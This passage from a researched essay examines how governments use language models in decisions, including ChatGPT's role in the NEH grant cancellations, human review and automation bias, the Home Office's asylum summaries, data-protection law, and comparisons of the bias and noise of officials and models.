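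The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a history of the case, describes how the judge could tell that the record was incomplete. Sworn statements, including McDonald's, showed that DOGE had helped choose the grants, yet the record contained nothing from DOGE. It also lacked several email attachments and a shared spreadsheet that officials had used in the review. In December 2025, the judge ordered the government to produce the missing material and let the plaintiffs question officials under oath.

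About 3,700 more documents followed in January 2026. The government withheld another 96 as privileged, but the judge ordered it to hand those over too. The scholarly societies behind one of the lawsuits publicised the ChatGPT process on 6 March, eleven months after the cancellations, according to *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a notice from ASALH, an association for the study of African American history.

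The spreadsheets showed Fox's prompts and ChatGPT's responses, but only testimony established that he and Cavanaugh had not read the applications and that McDonald had not known about ChatGPT. Fox had also told McDonald in an email that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh admitted in testimony that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

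The plaintiffs were fortunate that Fox had saved ChatGPT's answers. Officials had used the messaging app Signal, which automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon declined to penalise the government for this, because the plaintiffs could win without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep them out of court. If their other evidence had been weaker, the plaintiffs might have needed those messages.

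A freedom-of-information request might not have helped. When a watchdog group asked for DOGE's records in a separate case, the government refused, saying DOGE was not an agency covered by the law.

The duty to give reasons helped the grant recipients obtain the agency's files, but it did not decide the case. Emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts could hear claims about grants under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge therefore left that claim undecided and relied on the Constitution and DOGE's lack of authority. If higher courts rule that ordinary federal courts cannot hear such claims, the next recipients to lose grants may find it harder to obtain an agency's files.

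### Whether ChatGPT made a difference

ChatGPT may have been more a pretext than a source of bias. Fox had compiled his slanted list of search terms before he met the NEH's leaders. He testified that his later review was meant to find more grants to terminate, and McDonald understood that DOGE wanted "a clean slate". The officials cancelled more than 300 grants without marking them as DEI, in the judge's view because the awards dated from the Biden years.

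A "no" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant little protection. McDonald had asked DOGE to spare the projects whose explanations showed no connection with DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh had refused. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants solely because it had labelled them as DEI. But DOGE also cancelled most of the unlabelled grants, so the label seems to have affected the reason for a cancellation more often than whether a grant was cancelled. An unbiased model would probably have saved very few grants.

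The case is therefore weak evidence that language models are biased. The spreadsheets could provide better evidence, and they are now public, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026), a statement from one of the plaintiffs. A researcher could run a proper swap test on the description of the project on Chinese American veterans, if OpenAI still offers the version Fox used. We could learn something about ChatGPT from the result, but not much about why the grants were cancelled.

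ChatGPT did provide a large supply of reasons. NEH staff had looked at these grants and seen no connection with DEI. Without ChatGPT, Fox would have had to write hundreds of explanations himself, or ask the staff to reconsider and risk their objections. Officials could always invent justifications, but inventing this many used to take long enough for someone to notice how poor they were.

### A remedy after thirteen months

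The judge issued her final ruling thirteen months after the cancellations. In July 2025, she had provisionally suspended the cancellations and barred the NEH from giving the money to anyone else. She did not yet know about ChatGPT's role, and she thought the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its powers. She changed her mind about DOGE's powers because of the files and testimony.

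She did not order any payment in July, and in May 2026 the plaintiffs still did not have their grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, was due to receive $60,000 for a book about the theft of antiquities from a temple. She said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job, and DOGE cancelled the grant less than a month before the year began. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow in Chicago, had turned down other major work for a fellowship that depended on NEH money, then lost it.

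Even the final ruling only requires the government to withdraw the letters and stop treating the grants as cancelled. Claims for money owed under a contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reports a similar limit in another case, where the court blocked the freeze but said agencies could not be forced to pay the grants. The humanities ruling also doesn't punish Fox or Cavanaugh, because the plaintiffs sued them only in their official capacities.

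Getting this far took well-resourced plaintiffs, including the American Historical Association (more than 10,400 members), the Modern Language Association (more than 20,000) and the Authors Guild (more than 14,000). Their lawyers fought over missing documents, claims of privilege and the videos of the officials' testimony, which the judge allowed them to repost in March 2026, according to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*. A person refused a disability benefit usually has only one letter to go on and no reason to suspect that a model was involved.

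Still, the ruling helped people who could never have brought such a case themselves. The government argued that the court would need to examine each grant to see whether it really involved DEI. McMahon replied that this was irrelevant because DOGE had put all the grants through the same process, and she allowed a class action on behalf of the other recipients. In the Robodebt scandal, by contrast, each early tribunal ruling helped only one claimant. The grants case gives some support to Hedden and Raghavan's view that discrimination is easier to find and remove when it comes from a single system.

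The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The free-speech ground may be vulnerable. One federal appeals court has sided with grant recipients in a similar dispute, but Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges on another seemed to doubt that cutting DEI grants amounts to viewpoint discrimination. To reinstate the cancellations, the government would also have to defeat the other two grounds. If it won because the case belonged in a different court, the appeal judges might never rule on whether officials can blame a model. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so another agency could still try the same defence.

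## Whether human review keeps a decision accountable

Governments that use language models usually promise that an official will check the output or make the final decision. But the officials who cancelled the humanities grants made the final choice themselves without reading the applications. Human review keeps someone answerable for a decision only if the reviewer can find the model's mistakes and act on them.

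### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the original file, time to read it and the freedom to disagree with the model's output. Even with all of this, she may trust the model too much, so the agency should also check whether its reviewers ever disagree with the output.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a simple scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas (2019), in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*, reports that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Some lacked the time, and some feared repercussions from their supervisors.

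A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that review has failed, since an excellent model would rarely need correcting. The final error rate depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs she spoils:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Suppose a model gets 10,000 of 100,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the errors and overturns 3 per cent of the correct outputs leaves 6,000 errors and adds 2,700, for a total of 8,700. If she overturned 5 per cent of the correct outputs, the total would be 10,500, which is 500 more errors than with no review.

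An agency can't calculate c unless it knows which outputs were wrong. It could slip files with known errors into the caseload. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

### How people respond to a model's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more likely to follow advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than identical advice labelled as coming from a human expert.

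In the second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being judged, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. A reviewer with this bias would correct a model's errors about some groups and let its errors about others pass. But the pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, so the study is weaker evidence of such bias among officials than people sometimes assume. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch child-benefits scandal, which had just taken place, had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials may also have avoided answers they knew would look bad.

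Biased advice had a much larger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview. Without advice, or with unbiased recommendations from a simulated AI system, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, choosing its candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who had a low opinion of them.

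The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's job depended on their choices, so real officials might be more careful. The main candidates were also equally qualified, which made following the advice seem harmless. But biased advice often seems harmless to officials too. If a model slightly underrates claimants with Somali names, each assessment may seem reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. A caseworker who reads one file at a time can catch a wrong date or a missing fact, but is unlikely to notice a gap of four percentage points.

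People also adopt a model's plain mistakes. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an AI assistant they could consult. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results but didn't stop wrong answers from misleading them. Puzzles are very different from casework, but the participants could have checked every answer themselves.

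Human review may work better when officials form their own judgment before seeing an AI system's output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Its errors harmed participants' judgments more when they saw its output first. An agency could therefore have officials record a provisional view before they see a recommendation. This works less well with summaries, which save time mainly because officials read them first.

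The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a study of real officials. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, using an older kind of algorithm that scores the risk. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

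The screeners had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit that evidence. An official who relies on a model's summary can't make the same comparison, because she knows the evidence only through the summary.

### Whether review rules can do harm

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that requiring human review can be worse than not requiring it. Green examined 41 policies that require some form of human review. Some ban decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement.

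1. These policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
2. Experiments suggest that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. The promise of review nevertheless reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt tools that would otherwise seem too risky.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to catch the error, rather than on whoever chose the tool.

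Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that choice and provide evidence that its officials can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The second step is the easiest to challenge, because the Allegheny screeners did catch errors. Reviewers seem to do better when they have their own evidence and some experience of the work. This supports designing review properly more than abandoning it.

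Review also has purposes other than catching errors. A claimant can explain her circumstances to a person who has the legal power to decide, and that person can give a reason that a tribunal can test. Approving a tool in advance, however carefully, doesn't help someone whose case turns out to be unusual. Green can accept this, since an agency could both approve tools in advance and have people review individual cases. His third step is still persuasive, because a minister can announce that a human is "in the loop" long before anyone has tested whether that person notices mistakes.

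### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The British Home Office uses two language-model tools in asylum cases. One summarises claimants' interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and the other searches the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o through a Microsoft service. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that no published government document names the model. All caseworkers had the search tool from July 2025, and the summarising tool went into use on 27 April 2026.

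The department tested the summaries in two of its offices in 2024. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the only 26 caseworkers who answered the survey questions, 23 per cent, probably six people, were not fully confident in the summaries that remained.

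A sample of decisions from each group were of similar quality, and the checkers traced none of the faults they found to the tool. In an earlier answer to Parliament, the minister Norris said that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had agreed the methods. But caseworkers in the pilot never saw the faulty summaries that specialists had removed. The evaluation therefore shows that decision quality was similar when experts checked every summary first, which the Home Office no longer does.

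Specialists now check a small sample of summaries. Between April and July 2026 they reviewed 203, passing 139 and failing 45, or 22 per cent. The figures do not include an outcome for the other 19. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) reports that specialists examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the original 203.

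Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the tests differ. A summary now fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case, or score its factual consistency at 2 or below. As Illingworth points out, they also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score there can't make it fail. A summary might therefore omit something crucial and still pass. The 22 per cent could overstate the problem if specialists fail summaries that are merely unhelpful, or understate it if many passing summaries have serious omissions.

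Open Rights Group estimates that the checks covered 0.3 per cent of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the estimate compares the 203 checks with about 70,000 cases, which is four months at the department's average of 17,515 a month. The tool was in use for only about three of those months, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

Specialists can estimate the overall failure rate from a small percentage of summaries. If they chose the 203 at random, the rate is probably between 17 and 28 per cent, and a larger sample would only narrow that range. But their review doesn't protect people whose summaries aren't in the sample. On these figures, specialists would fail between 150 and 220 of every 1,000 summaries if they checked them all, but they would check only three. Caseworkers have to catch the faults in the rest. They can report faults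 to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The Home Office says that caseworkers decide and the tool only assists them. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* that caseworkers can't use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. In its quality checks, the department looks at whether they considered every document. Evaluators interviewed eleven caseworkers in the pilot, and none thought the summary had influenced a decision. But the University of Washington experiment suggests that people are often unaware of such influence.

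Critics doubt that caseworkers can save 23 minutes on a transcript and still read all of it. This may be possible because a long interview is quicker to read once you know roughly what it contains. Many caseworkers also know the case already. In a survey for the borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 73 per cent of respondents said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also makes the decision. But some caseworkers may be skimming. The Home Office could test this by giving some of them summaries with a known omission and checking whether they notice it.

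Caseworkers would find it hard to check a summary because it doesn't say where in the transcript each statement comes from. The designers left out such references in the pilot to keep the tool simple. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) adds that caseworkers have no duty to verify the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with the minister's answer, since a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary.

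Conditions for careful review were poor before the summaries were introduced. In the inspector's survey, which 252 caseworkers answered in July 2025, 84 per cent said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, while 2 per cent said they prioritised its quality. Caseworkers typically left after about 11 months. No main decision-making unit was meeting its quality target. Tuckett also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with this.

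A signature on a decision letter doesn't prove that anyone checked its sources. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* describes a refusal letter sent to a Moroccan woman who said she had fled forced marriage and abuse. The letter relied on a Home Office policy note from July 2021 that the tribunal judge could not find. If the note never existed, whoever signed the letter can't have read it. The use of AI is only an allegation, and nothing links the error to either of the department's tools.

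It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Neither figure isolates the effect of the tools, and the number of decisions may have fallen partly because fewer claims were waiting.

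### What claimants are told

A claimant can correct the record of her interview but never sees the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used". Neither tool was on the government's register of algorithms by October.

The Home Office says it doesn't tell claimants about the tool because it is an additional aid and caseworkers must still review the full transcript. This is a good example of what worries Green, because the department is using a promise of human review to justify withholding information that would let claimants check the model themselves.

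In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson say they think fairness entitles claimants to know that the department is using AI and to see the summary, so withholding it is likely to be unlawful. They also warn that a refusal may be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence. They think these risks are harder to excuse because human-rights law requires rigour when someone may face torture.

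The barristers accept that reducing the strain of reading long transcripts could improve decisions. They suggest a tool that would index the transcript instead of rewriting it, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture. A caseworker would then have to read the claimant's own words, so the tool couldn't misstate them, though it could still miss a relevant paragraph.

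Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* says the opinion could lead to legal challenges. The opinion rests on public information and states one side's case, and courts may disagree. Showing claimants the summary would be sensible whatever the law requires, because they are the most likely to notice a missing fact. This would take time, and some claimants would need an interpreter, but correcting a mistake before the decision is usually easier than correcting it on appeal.

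The tools have had little outside scrutiny. The inspector gathered the evidence for the June 2026 report before the summarising tool's rollout. The report's only paragraph on AI described the search tool's reliability as varied. Open Rights Group wants the inspector to investigate both tools. The group reports that the Home Office plans no independent audit, and the department has stopped testing the search tool.

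The Home Office has roughly measured inaccuracy but has hardly looked for bias. In the pilot, outcomes with and without summaries did not differ significantly for the most common nationality, and the numbers were too small to test other characteristics fully. Rickman's study of care records found that one model described men's needs more bluntly than women's without inventing much, a bias that comparing outcomes could miss. The Home Office could run the same test on old transcripts by changing the claimant's sex wherever the claim doesn't depend on it. Nationality would be harder to test, because changing it would usually change the claim.

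### The legal right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" lets agencies avoid the rule by having someone approve each output. European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that say human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

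The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that people will repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

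The same reasoning could apply to a model that recommends refusing a benefit, if officials nearly always follow its recommendations. It is harder to apply to a summary, which contains no score or recommendation, even though leaving out a fact can decide the outcome. A claimant would also have to prove how heavily the official relied on the output, and the agency holds most of the evidence for this.

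Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow fully automated decisions in more cases. They remain stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's religion, health or political opinions, and asylum files contain a lot of this data. After a significant automated decision, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

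Oddly, someone refused by a machine alone has a right to be told under these rules, but someone refused by a caseworker who relied on a machine's summary does not. The Home Office can therefore avoid the duty by arguing that its caseworkers are meaningfully involved. Claimants would have to rely on other law, such as the general duty of fairness on which the barristers base their opinion.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. It classes many systems for assessing asylum claims and eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Green would ask agencies to show that their reviewers catch errors,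 but the Act doesn't require this.

The EU's AI Act exempts some systems from its human oversight duty if they only perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment and don't profile people. The supplier of a summarising tool could try to rely on that exemption. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the government decisions it covers. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already on the market by the December 2027 date.

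## How human officials compare

Researchers have studied officials for much longer than they have studied language models, and many of their findings reflect poorly on officials. Critics who want people to keep making public decisions nevertheless assume that people make them better.

### Mercy and prejudice

Officials have discretion when the rules leave them a choice. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers have so much discretion that their everyday choices become the policy the public gets. A law may promise help to everyone in need, but a caseworker has too many files, vague goals and claimants who can't go elsewhere. She copes by taking shortcuts. She may concentrate on the people most likely to succeed, or ask fewer questions of those who seem honest. Lipsky didn't think anyone could write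 rules detailed enough to replace her judgment, because people's circumstances vary too much.

Discretion lets an official accept a late form from a claimant who was in hospital, but it also lets him accept late forms only from people he likes. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka worked for eight months as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency and drew on the experience in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He argues that officials under pressure tend to settle into one attitude: they process people without getting involved, look for cheats, or devote themselves to the claimants who seem to need them most. Zacka still defends discretion, because officials often have to weigh speed against fairness, or fairness against kindness, and no rule settles every such conflict. But claimants can't choose which official they meet, so their treatment can depend on that official's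 attitude.

An agency can use a single prompt to set how a model assesses every claimant's file. If that prompt stresses signs of fraud, the model may be biased toward finding fraud in all of them.

Researchers have run swap tests on officials too. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Corrado Giulietti, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 American public offices, including school districts, libraries and sheriffs. The offices answered 72 per cent of emails signed with typically white names, and the rate was almost four percentage points lower for typically Black names. Some tests of models have found gaps of about this size, but mostly in favour of Black names. Answering an email is much simpler than deciding a claim, so officials may be more or less biased when they decide claims.

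### How far officials differ on similar cases

The best-known evidence of inconsistency among human officials comes from American asylum decisions. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and 88 per cent with another. In one regional office, officers' approval rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 per cent. Results also varied with the judge's sex and previous career.

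If the court assigned its cases at random, the two Miami judges should have seen a similar mix. They would have reached opposite results in at least 83 of every 100 applications if both had decided the same ones. If each application has one right answer, one judge must have been wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates add up to at least 83 per cent. The figures can't show which judge made more mistakes.

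US immigration judges still differ widely in how often they grant asylum. TRAC, a research organisation that analyses US government records, publishes a report on each judge. In San Francisco, judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 per cent over the six years to August 2025, the widest range TRAC found in any court. Part of such a range may come from differences in caseload, since some judges mainly hear the cases of children or detained people. TRAC's *Asylum Decisions Vary Widely Across Judges and Courts* explains that comparisons within a court are meaningful if the court assigns cases at random, and it compares only judges with at least 100 decisions.

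Judges who hear appeals about disability benefits also vary widely in how often they rule for claimants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, studied their decisions from 2007 to 2015 and adjusted for differences between claimants. It estimated in 2017 that a typical claimant's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

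These differences between officials are far larger than most of the gaps researchers have found in how models treat people with different names. But the comparison is unfair to officials, because anyone could have the bad luck to get a harsh judge, while a gap based on names harms the same people every time.

### Adding up bias and noise

Random variation between officials is a form of noise, a term that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised in *Noise* (2021). They combine noise with bias using a standard statistical rule:

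mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose officials score claims from 0 to 100 and each claim has a correct score. An official's error is the score they give minus the correct score. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how far they spread around that average.

The rule follows from algebra. Each error is b + d, where b is the bias, or average error, and d is the remainder. The square of the error is b² + 2bd + d². Because d averages zero, the middle term disappears when we average over all cases. The average squared error is therefore b² plus the average of d², which is noise squared.

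Officials with no shared bias and a spread of 10 points have a mean squared error of 0² + 10² = 100. A model that scores Somali claimants 6 points too low on average, with a spread of 2, has a mean squared error of 6² + 2² = 40 for them, so by this measure it is more accurate than the officials. But the officials score claimants too low only about half the time, while the model, if its errors follow a bell curve, scores more than 99 in 100 Somali claimants too low.

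Whether a Somali claimant would be better off with an official depends on how strong her claim is. The table assumes that both sets of errors follow a bell curve and that the pass mark is 60.

| Right score | Chance that an official refuses | Chance that the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 42% | 98% |
| 65 | 31% | 69% |
| 70 | 16% | 2% |
| 75 | 7% | almost 0% |

A claimant with a strong case is safer with the model, which almost never makes a large mistake, but one who only just qualifies is much safer with an official, and appeals widen that difference. If two officials decide independently, a claimant who deserves 65 points loses both the initial decision and the appeal about 10 per cent of the time. If the model decides both, she loses both at least 48 per cent of the time, because its bias is the same at each stage.

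An agency that checked only overall accuracy would miss this. If a tenth of claimants were Somali and the model had no bias against anyone else, its mean squared error across all claimants would be 7.6, compared with 100 for the officials.

In practice, officials often share a bias, which the example leaves out. If they also scored Somali claimants 6 points too low on average, their mean squared error for that group would be 136. Reducing their noise would be expensive, because the agency would have to average the scores of 25 independent officials on every file to cut the spread from 10 points to 2. The agency might be able to correct the model's bias by finding the cause, such as a penalty for unfamiliar English. Adding 6 points to every Somali claimant's score would be quicker but may be unlawful.

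Mean squared error also gives equal weight to scores that are too high and scores that are too low, which makes it a poor measure for asylum cases.

### Models and judges on the same case

Few researchers have given people and models the same legal decision to make. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges more than precedent did, while precedent had more influence on GPT-4o and on law students who had taken part in the earlier experiment.

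In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o's replies acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a further experiment in which judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which does not name the models.

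Posner thinks experienced judges often have good reasons to depart from the rules, and he asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. He doesn't conclude that models would make better judges, and for close cases he prefers a person: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

His argument is weaker for routine public decisions. The war crimes experiment shows that sympathy affected the judges but not that it improved their rulings. A judge who is lenient towards a likeable defendant may be harsh towards one whose accent or manner she dislikes. Someone who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is probably better off if the decision doesn't depend on anyone's sympathy. But some laws give officials discretion, for example to cancel a debt that would cause hardship. A model that treated hardship as irrelevant would misapply such a law.

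### What counts as reasonable

Laws often require people to act reasonably instead of setting a fixed number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for reasonable quantities in 25 legal situations. They also surveyed 500 members of the public, asking about half for reasonable quantities and the rest for ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but usually varied less. Most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home.

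The models tended to allow the government more time than people did. Their median answer was 15 minutes for a traffic stop, compared with people's 12, and 12 weeks for the wait before a criminal trial, compared with people's 6. The gap was much larger for how long the government may detain an immigrant in order to deport them, with a median of 90 days for the models and 10 for people. The models' answers also varied more than people's on this question, so the models are not always the more uniform group.

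Patel and colleagues suggest that models may favour the government. The 90 days could also come from American law, which generally gives the government that long to remove someone after a final deportation order. The models may have reproduced the legal limit while people gave their own opinions. That would resemble GPT-4o's preference for precedent over sympathy. Immigration officials would presumably know the 90-day rule too, so a survey of them might have found a smaller difference.

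The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated respondents than to those of other people. An agency that used a model to decide what is reasonable would therefore give their views a little more weight.

### What counts as a fair share

People and models also differ about how to divide scarce things. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used data from 150 people who had each judged ten imaginary divisions of a treasure among four pirates. The researchers gave the same questions in the same order to GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller DeepSeek model, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

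In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to you and your share is worth $73. Your share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. The division is envy-free if nobody prefers another pirate's share to their own. When the items can't be split, there may be no way to satisfy everyone, so theorists have also defined weaker standards. One allows you to envy another pirate if removing a single item from his share would end the envy.

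Each model gave the same answer as the matching person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. The mismatches partly reflect disagreement among the people themselves. If three people in four accept a particular share, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 75 per cent of them.

People and models ranked the standards similarly, but the models were stricter. About half the time, people accepted a share that met only a weaker standard, while the most advanced models almost never did. When both sides could gain from a swap, every model accepted it in more than 80 per cent of cases, while people accepted it in less than half. Many people also agreed to swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

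A strict model is a poor fit for a public body that never has enough for everyone. A housing office can't give every family a flat they wouldn't swap for another family's. Han and colleagues warn that a strict model may reject divisions that the people affected would have accepted. However, the models in this experiment judged their own shares, whereas an official divides things among other people. The questions also left out need, which is the basis for awarding most public benefits.

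None of these experiments compared a model with trained caseworkers on real files. An agency that wants to know whether a model would do better than its own staff has to run that comparison itself.

### Whose discrimination is easier to find

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Someone who suspects an official of prejudice has to infer her motives from her words and her other decisions, and she may hide her reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can rerun a decision with one detail changed, and examine the data its designers used and the outcome they trained it to predict. They add that this depends on the law making organisations keep the necessary records and let investigators see them.

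People misreport their reasons even when they have no motive to lie. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Models can also favour a file because of its position, and their explanations are unreliable too, so neither humans nor models have a clear advantage in this respect.

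A more important difference is that a model's decisions can easily be rerun. In the earlier example of a four-point swap gap, a tester needed about 680 files, which a model could process within hours. An investigator can't easily get an official to decide the same file twice without her noticing, so he has to compare her approval rates for different groups. To detect a difference between 62 and 58 per cent with the same reliability, he would need about 2,350 cases from each group. If she decided 300 cases a year, half from each group, that would take nearly 16 years. Even then, the difference might come from the claims themselves rather than from bias.

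A proprietary language model offers only part of this advantage. Kleinberg and his three co-authors were writing about programs that predict a particular outcome, such as which job applicants will perform well. A language model isn't trained to predict an outcome of this kind, so an investigator has none to examine. The investigator also needs the agency's prompt and the same version of the model to rerun a claimant's file. If either is missing, the claimant may be worse off than if an official had decided alone, since a court can at least compare the official's reasons with the evidence she read.

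*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) identifies another advantage of ordinary bureaucracy, which is that people can fight the category an official has put them in if they know what it is. When American lenders avoided whole Black neighbourhoods, anyone who looked at a map could see the discrimination, but individual credit scores were harder to campaign against. A claimant who knows that a benefit has a limit of 16 hours' work a week can show that she worked 15. If a model rates her claim as weak, she may have nothing specific to dispute unless the official gives her a legal reason.

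### Testimony, discipline and refusal

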